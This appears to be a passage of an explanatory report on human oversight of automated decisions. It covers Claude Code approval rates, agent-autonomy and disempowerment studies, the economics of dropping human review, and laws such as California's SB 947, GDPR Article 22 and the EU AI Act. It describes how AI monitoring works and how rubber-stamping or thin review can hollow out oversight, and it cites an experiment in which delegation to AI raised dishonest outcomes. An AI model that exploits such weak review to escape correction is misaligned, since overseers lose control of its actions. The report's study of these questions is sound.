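In Anthropic's data on real-world usage, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show whether users review them carefully. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They seem to exercise more judgement over the overall plan than over each step, so auditors have reason to count the two kinds of approval separately.

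These habits change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more help. Not every interruption meant the user had caught an error. In about a third, the user supplied missing technical information or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

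Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because a Claude model classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. Involvement also doesn't mean authority, since a person who approves everything counts as involved.

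Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Anyone who later measures Claude Code's approval rate will have to count the user's approvals separately from the software's, because a combined count would not measure human oversight.

### Disempowerment in conversations

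People also hand over personal decisions to AI, such as whether to leave a partner. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill or taking advice does not count by itself.

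The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated this potential in each conversation from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. They found that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken regretted or similarly distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

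The data come from one company's chatbot, and the researchers could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of people's ratings, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated conversations with potential disempowerment more favorably than average, so satisfaction scores would be a poor way to detect it.

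The rates do not measure how much decision-making people have delegated. Under the study's definitions, handing a technical task to Claude does not count as disempowerment, so a company could let Claude make all its engineering decisions without raising the rates.

### Indicators for a whole society

Besides AI's share of major corporate decisions, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation and how much AI systems spend without supervision. The evidence on each is uneven, and organisations could manipulate all three measures.

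For corporate decisions, AI companies publish some partial figures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. OpenAI's disclosures imply that its monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review. Companies publish such figures voluntarily and choose their own measures, so Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body to set a common standard.

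Even the 26% is a share of work, not of major decisions. People at these companies still set the broad direction and approve the release of models. A company that had to report AI's share of major decisions could define "major" narrowly, split one large decision into many small ones, or have an executive sign each recommendation. Cigna, for example, could have reported every PxDx refusal as a human decision. An inspector could make these tactics harder by choosing decisions at random and checking the criteria used, the time spent and any overrides.

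Unsupervised spending by AI agents is difficult to measure from an AI developer's records. Anthropic's sample of agent actions included cryptocurrency trades, but the company could not tell whether anyone's money had moved. Banks and payment companies can see when money moves, but not necessarily whether a person made the decision. They could ask customers to label payments that an agent starts. But a company that wanted its unsupervised spending to look low could add an approval button and have an employee click it without reviewing the payments, or approve a large budget once and call everything within it supervised.

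Where laws are public, anyone can measure their complexity, for example by counting words, exceptions and cross-references. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the rules they live under. A parliament could improve its score by passing a short law and leaving the details to an agency's software. Even without manipulation, the score could improve while legislators lose real authority, for example if an AI system drafts a law in simple language and they pass it without considering the alternatives.

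Nobody has established what value of any of these indicators would be dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds among the open research questions, along with how to tell AI that helps people decide from AI that displaces them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military systems alone, researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, and suggests tracking the same measures over time. Governments could start collecting this data before the thresholds are known. They would need to keep the definitions fixed from year to year, because a company that can redefine "supervised" can report steady human control while handing more of its decisions to AI.

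## Calculating what an organisation gains by dropping human review

Once an organisation has measured its reviewers' detection rate, it can calculate whether their work pays for itself. Sometimes it doesn't, even though society would gain from keeping the reviewers.

### The review-cost model

Let c be the cost of reviewing one decision, r the system's error rate and d the detection rate. (In the accuracy formulas above, the error rate was 1 − a, and r meant the share of errors that a reviewer corrects.) L is the organisation's own loss from each error, such as a refund or a lost customer, and H is the external harm from each error. Reviewers prevent an error in a share r × d of decisions, so review pays for the organisation if

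r × d × L > c

Society also counts the external harm, so it gains from review if

r × d × (L + H) > c

Suppose, for illustration, that an insurer spends $10 to have a person review a claim. Its system gets 2% of claims wrong, reviewers catch half of those errors, and each error costs the insurer $200 and other people $3,000. In 100 claims, the insurer would spend $1,000 on review and catch one error, saving itself $200. It would therefore gain $800 by dropping review, but society as a whole, including the insurer, would lose $2,200.

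At these costs, the insurer gains from review only if the system's error rate is above 10%, but society gains at any error rate above 0.625%. Between those two rates, an insurer acting in its own interest will drop reviews that would benefit society.

Now suppose that a better system cuts the error rate to 0.5%. Review then saves society only $8 a claim by preventing errors, which is less than it costs. Anyone who still wants a person to decide every claim has to argue that legitimacy and the ability to contest decisions are worth at least another $2 a claim. Review also costs more than it saves if reviewers catch too few errors. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, review would save $8.70 a claim even at the original 2% error rate.

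These figures are averages, and errors do far more harm on some claims than on others. If wrongly refusing cancer treatment does $30,000 of external harm, reviewing such a claim saves society about $75 even when the system is wrong only 0.5% of the time. An insurer could therefore stop reviewing most claims and still review the few where an error would do the most damage.

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. If they overturn a share s of the system's right answers, and each wrong override does as much damage as a system error, review saves society

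[r × d − (1 − r) × s] × (L + H)

At a 2% error rate, the saving from review falls from $32 to about $16 per claim if reviewers overturn 0.5% of the system's right answers, and to 64 cents if they overturn 1%. If the system's error rate is 0.5% and reviewers overturn 0.5% of its right answers, review adds about $8 in losses per claim on top of its $10 cost.

Field evidence is mixed on whether human overrides improve decisions. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) describes a study of teacher recruitment in Ghana. In that study, full automation did better than evaluators assisted by AI, because the evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and graded in their own way. In a lending study from the same survey, people improved loan evaluations by correcting bad recommendations, especially when they had a lot of information about the case.

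### Which term each measure changes

| Measure | What it changes | Does it lose force as r falls? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to review | Adds an expected penalty for dropping review | No, if inspectors can recognise rubber-stamping |
| Workplace rules | Raise d and lower s, often at a higher c | Yes, because review can save the organisation at most r × L |
| Liability | Moves part of H into L | Yes |
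| Insurance | Turns expected losses into a premium, which can be lower if d is high | Yes |
| Tax on unreviewed decisions | Adds a charge for dropping review | No |
| Subsidy for review | Lowers c | No |
| Ownership by the people affected | Makes the owners count H as their own loss | Yes |
| Procurement rules | Add the loss of a contract to the cost of dropping review | No |

With the 2% system, review would become profitable if a court made the insurer pay for 27% of the external harm. With the 0.5% system, review would lose money even under full liability, because the insurer would spend $10 to save $8. Dropping review is then a good result if its only purpose is to prevent errors. If its purpose is to keep an accountable person in charge, society needs a measure that does not depend on the error rate. A charge of just over $10 for each unreviewed claim would preserve review however accurate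 the system became.

Such a charge also encourages rubber-stamping. An employee who glances at a claim for a second before signing it costs the insurer a few cents and catches nothing. Unless inspectors test how often reviewers catch mistakes, the insurer can avoid the charge by paying employees to sign claims without reviewing them.

Company law may also require less checking as systems improve. Directors have a duty to monitor what their company does, but Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that once a tool outperforms human tax specialists, directors could probably meet that duty without having people verify its work. Fagan compares this to accountants, whom nobody expects to check a pocket calculator by hand. Directors might only need to make sure that the tool stays better than people, for example by keeping the software up to date.

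### Why two competitors both drop review

Competition adds to the pressure to drop review, because a firm that does so can use the savings to undercut its rival. The table shows made-up annual profits, in millions of dollars, for two firms.

| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| Firm A drops review | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

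If B keeps review, A earns 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 8 by dropping it too and 6 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping review whatever B does, and B is in the same position. They end up with 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. Their price cuts cancel each other out, and their errors may have driven some customers away from both. Part of the lost profit goes to customers as lower prices, so to show that society is worse off, one has to add the external harm to the figures in the table.

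A charge of 4 for dropping human review leads both firms to keep it instead of dropping it. A firm that drops review now earns 9 instead of 13 if its rival keeps it, and 4 instead of 8 if its rival drops it too. Keeping review earns 10 or 6 in the same two cases, so it is the better choice in both. Neither firm pays the charge, and each earns 2 more than it would have without one. The charge has to be higher than 3 for both firms to keep review. With a charge of 2.5, a firm whose rival keeps review would still drop it and earn 10.5, while the rival would do better to keep it.

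Like the 20 companies in the earlier example, two firms that compete year after year might keep human review even without a charge for dropping it, in this case if they value next year's money at 60% or more of this year's. But each has to notice when the other drops review, and rubber-stamping is hard to see from outside.

The table does not apply if customers can see poor decisions and punish them. The only firm to drop review might then earn 9 instead of 13, so neither firm would want to go first. This is plausible for a shop whose chatbot gives useless answers, but less so for an employer whose software rejects good applicants, because applicants rarely learn why they failed and were never the employer's customers. The table also does not describe a public agency without competitors, which may drop review to save money. States that automate their armies can face similar payoffs, but no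 authority above them can impose the charge.

If reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, a charge that kept both firms using human review would harm the people it was meant to protect.

### Whether people value human decisions enough to pay for them

In the insurance example, the insurer would voluntarily keep human review only if customers paid at least $8 more per claim for it. Experiments on related choices suggest that some people might pay for human involvement, but that companies could not count on it.

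People value making decisions themselves. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found the point at which each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and handing it to someone else. They then asked participants to value the monetary gambles equivalent to those two options, with no decision attached. Most participants had been willing to accept a less valuable gamble to stay in control. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) repeated the experiment with both individuals and teams. They closely replicated the result for individuals and found no overall difference between the two groups.

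That preference doesn't necessarily help human reviewers. Someone who files an insurance claim has already given up the decision, and must accept a stranger's judgement or a machine's. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with money at stake, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both people and AI, even after learning that either would do better than they would themselves. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to a person.

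In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) found the same preference in a moral choice. Their 5,639 participants could choose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net that would protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or they could delegate the choice. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. In the first study, 17% of participants delegated when they could hand the choice to an AI, compared with 6.75% when they could hand it to another person. In the second, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

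In the second study, participants were also more likely to delegate to an AI when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (29.7% versus 25.9%), and less likely to delegate to a person (15.9% versus 20.7%). Those who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities higher when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech interpret these higher ratings as a way of justifying the decision to hand over responsibility. For a manager who feels the same way, dropping human review saves money and also lifts some of the burden of hard decisions, a benefit the model leaves out.

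Delegation may also increase the external harm. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, 95% of participants in one set of experiments were honest when they did a task themselves. About 75% were honest when they delegated it to an AI by giving explicit rules, and 12% to 16% were honest when they instructed the AI in another way. The model holds H constant when review disappears, which may be too optimistic if managers ask software to do things they would not do themselves.

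### Customers' reactions to human involvement

A field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks comes closer to what customers want from a company. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained a model that predicted with 73% accuracy whether borrowers would default on personal loans. Twenty-seven bankers then assessed loans with its help and had the final say over the advice. Their recommendations differed from the AI's but were not significantly more or less accurate.

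In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, customers at two bank branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice, and then decided again. Of the 130 people analysed, 45 received advice from an AI, 42 received advice from a banker working with the AI, and 43 received the same joint advice but were told only about the banker. A lottery paid some of them the result of one of their decisions. Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's advice, especially for riskier loans, and this left them better off. They followed it about as closely when they didn't know that AI had played a part. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people follow the advice mainly by increasing their emotional trust, and found no evidence that it made them expect better advice.

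The experiment shows that a banker made the advice more persuasive, but it doesn't show how much customers would pay for a banker's involvement, because the advice was free. The result also gives the bank a reason to keep the appearance of human judgement. If customers respond to a banker's presence rather than to any improvement in the advice, a banker who signs off on it without reading it might attract them just as well.

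Buyers don't always pay more for human work. In two stock-forecasting experiments reported in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants offered more for an algorithm's advice than for advice from financial experts or peers, although the algorithm's advice was no more accurate. In an art auction described in Irlenbusch's survey, buyers on average offered almost the same for AI and human work. People with a positive view of technology paid more for AI art once they knew its origin, while those hostile to AI strongly preferred human work. Listeners in another study were willing to pay much less for music after learning that AI had made it. On a truck-sharing platform, a voice chatbot that began by disclosing that it was an AI got 11% fewer responses from drivers.

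Art and music are imperfect comparisons, because buyers may value the artist's effort for its own sake. Loan and membership applications are closer to the decisions organisations are automating. In Visa's interview *AI’s growing role in consumer decision making*, a Wharton marketing professor says that applicants were happier and liked the brand more when a person accepted them. A lender could gain that goodwill by having employees deliver acceptances while software handled refusals, even though refused applicants most need someone who can change the decision.

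Employers face mixed incentives too. Irlenbusch reports that AI evaluation reduced applications in one hiring experiment, particularly among less competitive women. But in a field experiment on technology recruitment, telling candidates that AI would evaluate them raised women's completion rate by about 30 percentage points relative to men's. Applicants may prefer a machine if they expect human evaluators to be biased.

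Some companies have brought people back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again, and its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. That year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had linked to a voice bot, after its union challenged them. Customers notice bad service quickly, so L is large and the table of two competing firms may not apply. Neither case is evidence that companies will restore human review when errors mainly hurt outsiders, and the union's challenge makes it hard to credit the Australian reversal to the market alone.

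Certification could make careful review visible to customers and give companies a reason to pay for it. A useful certificate would report the share of seeded errors that reviewers caught and the share of right answers they overturned, because a certificate that required only a human signature would reward rubber-stamping. Even then, the insurer would keep review only if the certificate brought in more than $8 a claim after the cost of testing. Competition between certifiers could weaken the tests, because a company would prefer the certifier with the easiest one.

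### Why an employer may leave decisions with people

An employer can have another reason to keep people in charge, even if customers don't care. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who hold authority work harder at finding good options. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model by replacing the superior's study with an AI, which finds the employer's best option with probability E at no extra cost. An employee learns the options' values with probability e, which takes effort g(e).

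The employee gains b from their own favourite option and βb from the employer's, where β lies between 0 and 1. If the AI decides, the employee's findings count only when the AI finds nothing, so the employee works up to the point where

g′(e) = (1 − E) × b

If the employee decides, their findings always count, and they work up to the point where

g′(e) = (1 − Eβ) × b

Except in the limiting case where β is 1, the right-hand side is larger when the employee decides, so the employee puts in more effort. Athey and colleagues say that employees who stop trying because the AI usually decides have fallen "asleep at the wheel".

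The employer has to weigh this extra effort against the risk that the employee will choose what suits the employee. In this example, the employer gets 100 from its own favourite option and 90 from the employee's, β is 0.5, b is 0.6 and the cost of effort is e²/2. The employer can then expect the following.

| How often the AI finds the best option | Employee's success rate if the employee decides | Employee's success rate if the AI decides | Employer's gain if the employee decides | Employer's gain if the AI decides |
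|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 30% | 68.0 | 63.5 |
| 80% | 36% | 12% | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| 90% | 33% | 6% | 90.0 | 90.5 |

When the AI succeeds 80% of the time, it finds a good option more than twice as often as the employee, yet the employer still does better by leaving the employee in charge. Leaving the employee in charge stops being better once the AI succeeds 87.5% of the time. In this example, the employee's favourite option provides 90% of the best payoff, and the employer will hand authority to an AI whose success rate reaches that fraction, whatever the cost of effort.

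An employer may choose a worse AI than the best available to keep people working. Athey and colleagues call such a system "unreliable AI" if it holds decision-making authority. If people hold authority, the employer may prefer an "antagonistic AI" whose recommendations they dislike, so that they work harder to find an alternative. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives the example of hiring managers who favour people like themselves. An unbiased AI could provoke them into reading every application so that they can argue for their preferred candidate. This benefits an employer that wants applications read, but the managers can still act on their bias. The paper's other two types are "augmentation AI", which supports people who keep authority, and "replacement AI", which is reliable enough to take over.

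The model is theoretical, but some evidence supports its mechanism. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters screened résumés less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much. Irlenbusch reports that automated investment advice works best when investors can still ignore it, because that freedom keeps them engaged.

This suggests that giving reviewers the final say could help them catch more errors without making review much more expensive. An employer would let them keep it only while their effort was worth more to the company than letting the AI decide. In the insurance example, even reviewers who caught every error would save the insurer only $4 a claim, so a more attentive reviewer would still not be worth $10.

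## Writing a legal duty to have a person decide

A legislature can require human review even when it costs an employer more than it saves. The law's drafters have to decide which decisions the duty covers, how much an employer must rely on a system before the duty applies, what the reviewer must do, what the affected person must be told, who can enforce the duty and what the penalty is for a breach. California made these choices in SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027.

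### How SB 7 became SB 947

State senator Jerry McNerney had already got a broader bill, SB 7, through the legislature in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, SB 7 covered virtually all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. It also required most employers to give notice before using a system. The law firm Fisher Phillips noted that legislators had removed a worker's right to appeal before passing the bill.

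Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and to a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input. He also wanted to see how the state's new privacy regulations worked first (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

McNerney's second bill left out the advance notices and the ban on customer ratings. Unions supported it, and business groups, Uber and Lyft opposed it. *SB 947* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June draft, describes a survey cited by a union-led coalition. In that survey, 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those managers let it decide alone. If those figures are right, a simple ban on fully automated decisions would have required only about 12% of managers to change anything.

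The June draft still covered contractors and required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", but the final version does neither. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' right to sue for damages and changed the bill so that the Labor Commissioner may, rather than must, enforce the law.

### Which decisions, and how much reliance

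The enacted text, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies only to discipline and dismissal. An error in either can cost someone their income, and the narrow scope limits compliance costs. But an employer may still let software allocate shifts, and an employee who is given no shifts loses as much pay as one who is dismissed.

The amount of review the law requires depends on how much the employer relies on the system. An employer may not rely "solely" on it. An employer that "primarily relies" on it must have a person corroborate the decision and notify the employee. An employer that relies on it less has neither duty.

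National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the statute does not define "primarily relies". Suppose software gives an employee a score of 31 out of 100, and a manager glances at the file and fires the employee. The manager can say that the score was only one factor. A legislature could instead presume primary reliance wherever managers follow the system in, say, 95% of cases. That would be easy to check, but managers could avoid the presumption by overriding the system at random, and it would also apply to employers whose systems are just accurate. Canada's directive avoids the problem by covering any system that assists a decision, but it therefore also covers many harmless systems.

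California's answer is to shift the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause appears to contain a drafting error. It applies once a system has helped to make a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but legislators deleted "deactivation" elsewhere and put "termination" in the rest of the sentence. An employer could therefore argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses someone.

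### What the reviewer must do

The reviewer must corroborate the decision with the data behind the system's output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss anyone. Formally, the reviewer can therefore veto the output, but the employer can still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

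The word "or" is a weakness. The committee's analysis describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who compared a driver's score with the cameras' count of incidents would find that the two matched and confirm the score. Only someone who watched the footage or asked the driver would find the mistake. The "independent investigation" in the June draft would have made it easier to demand that kind of check.

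SB 947 also does not set a minimum review time or require training. Under California's stricter privacy regulations, a decision counts as human only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. SB 947 leaves those regulations in force for the businesses they cover, which must comply from January 2027.

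The reviewer can stop a dismissal that the system recommends but cannot add one, which helps the duty stay justified as the technology improves. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 dismissals, of which 20 are mistaken, and a reviewer stops half of the mistaken ones and 2% of the justified ones. Ten employees avoid a wrongful dismissal, but about 20 keep jobs they should have lost, so total errors rise from 20 to about 30. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time, the duty still does more good than harm if a wrongful dismissal is more than about twice as bad as a mistaken reprieve, and many people would accept that it is. If only one of the 1,000 recommendations were mistaken, a wrongful dismissal would have to be more than about 40 times as bad.

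### Notice, enforcement and the price of a breach

The employer must send a written notice when it tells the employee of the decision. The notice must state that the employer primarily relied on a system and that a person corroborated the output, and it must name a contact. The employee can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used. The law does not entitle them to the reviewer's reasons or to an appeal.

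An employer that believes it did not rely primarily on the system sends no notice. The employee may then never learn that software was involved, and so never trigger the shift in the burden of proof. Some of the patients who sued Cigna had the same problem.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. Suppose that proper corroboration costs $150 in staff time and the penalty is the only sanction. If p is the chance of a penalty, complying pays only when

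p × 500 > 150

which means that p must exceed 30%. If the chance is 2%, the expected penalty is $10, and the state would have to raise the penalty above $7,500 to make compliance pay.

Preventing errors also saves the employer something. In the notation of the review-cost model, with F as the penalty, complying pays if

r × d × L + p × F > c

Review saves the employer an average of $50 per case if the system is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers catch half of its errors, and each wrongful dismissal costs $2,000. The threshold then falls to 20%. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, review saves $10 and the threshold rises to 28%, so the law depends more on inspections as systems become more accurate.

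Rubber-stamping may be cheaper than either complying or openly breaking the law. If signing a corroboration form without review costs a manager $5, genuine review costs $145 more. Ignoring any errors it prevents, genuine review is worth the extra cost only if signing blindly raises the chance of a penalty by at least 29 percentage points. Inspections that look only at signed forms will not raise the chance that much.

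An employer risks more than $500. Suits by the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor can seek punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists reinstatement among the possible remedies. If the Commissioner counted a missing review and a missing notice as two violations, the 30% threshold would fall to 15%. Employees have no separate right to sue under SB 947, but National Law Review expects some to try suing under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees enforce the labour code for themselves and their colleagues. Employers cannot know how much such claims add to their risk until courts rule on them.

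### The European rule and the Uber fine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

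The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer. The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. That test resembles California's "primarily relies", but it also applies to the company that supplies the score. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had also scrutinised a claim of human review. It found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating some drivers.

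The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as apparent detours to raise the fare. The authority also found that software permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. Uber denies this and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed the fine.

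Under California's SB 947, the penalty for 126 violations would be $63,000, and the bill would protect the drivers only if they counted as employees. The Dutch fine was 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). A penalty that grows with the company can deter even if the chance of paying it is small. But the French regulator received the complaint in 2020, so the drivers waited six years for a decision that Uber may still overturn.

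The case settles little about rubber-stamping. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), so it did not have to say how much intervention would have been enough. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Dutch draft guidance says reviewers need real authority to overrule the system. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that reviewers should also see why the system flagged a particular person, have time to disagree, and disagree often enough to prove that they can. The last suggestion works badly for accurate systems, because a good reviewer would rarely have reason to disagree.

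Article 22 may change. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early draft by the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. The existing rule applies until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

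### Review on request in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has loosened the rule it inherited from the EU. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can make automated decisions on the basis of its own "legitimate interests" (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). It must tell people about the decisions and let them contest the results, including through human review. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so having a person merely sign off on a decision should not exempt it from the rules.

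Review on request directs reviewers to the cases where they are most likely to help. Suppose a system gets 1% of 10,000 decisions wrong, and 30% of the people it wrongs ask for a review, compared with 3% of everyone else. Reviewers then see 327 cases, about 9% of which are errors. At that error rate, they can improve results even if checking all 10,000 decisions would make results worse.

The other 70 errors go uncorrected because nobody asked for a review. Some people will not know they can ask for one, and others cannot wait for one. Review on request is therefore a reasonable substitute for routine review where asking is easy and errors are obvious to the people they affect. It helps rejected job applicants much less, because they rarely know what the system got wrong.

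### Designing for oversight under the AI Act

Whether Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act apply depends first on what a system is used for, rather than on how much weight the organisation gives its output. They cover uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, dismissal, credit scoring and public benefits, with exceptions for systems that do not materially influence a decision.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a watch list, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

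Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must inform people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

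These articles set stricter requirements for the reviewer's position than SB 947 does, but outside biometric identification they do not require a person to make or confirm each decision. One trained employee with a dashboard and a stop button might be enough to comply. That arrangement suits a system that is more accurate than its overseer, if the overseer can recognise when the system's performance has deteriorated. It is less useful to a dismissed worker who wants a person to review the case.

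The duties may also start later than planned. According to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament approved an amendment in June 2026 that moves the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, though member states still had to formally approve it at that point.

### Reserving insurance denials to clinicians

Several US states require a clinician to make decisions like the one about Nick van Terheyden's blood test. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has allowed only a physician or another competent licensed professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and any tool an insurer uses must take account of the patient's own clinical history. Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, wholly or partly, since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required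 a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. California's AB 1979 extends the idea to treatment by barring hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

These insurance laws avoid the argument over "solely" and "primarily" by requiring a clinician to make the decision. Like a rule that lets only officials cut benefits, they restrict only decisions against the person, so software can still approve care.

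These laws don't remove the incentive to rubber-stamp. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed 300,000 refusals in about 100 hours. At five minutes a file, that work would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for two months. An insurer that had to pay for those hours would probably refuse fewer small claims, which could help patients more than the reviews themselves. But insurers could keep signing refusals in batches if they expected no inspection. The laws also miss many patients, because federal law largely shields health plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance rules.

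| Law | What triggers the duty | What the person must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947 | Primary reliance on a system for discipline or dismissal | Corroborate the output | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Intervene if the person asks, under the contract and consent exceptions | In force, with amendments to the GDPR under negotiation |
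| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Review the decision if the person asks | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk use | Oversee the system, with power to override or stop it | Parliament has approved a delay to December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| California SB 1120 | Denial, delay or change of care on medical grounds | Make the decision | In force |

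### Whether people can do what the law asks

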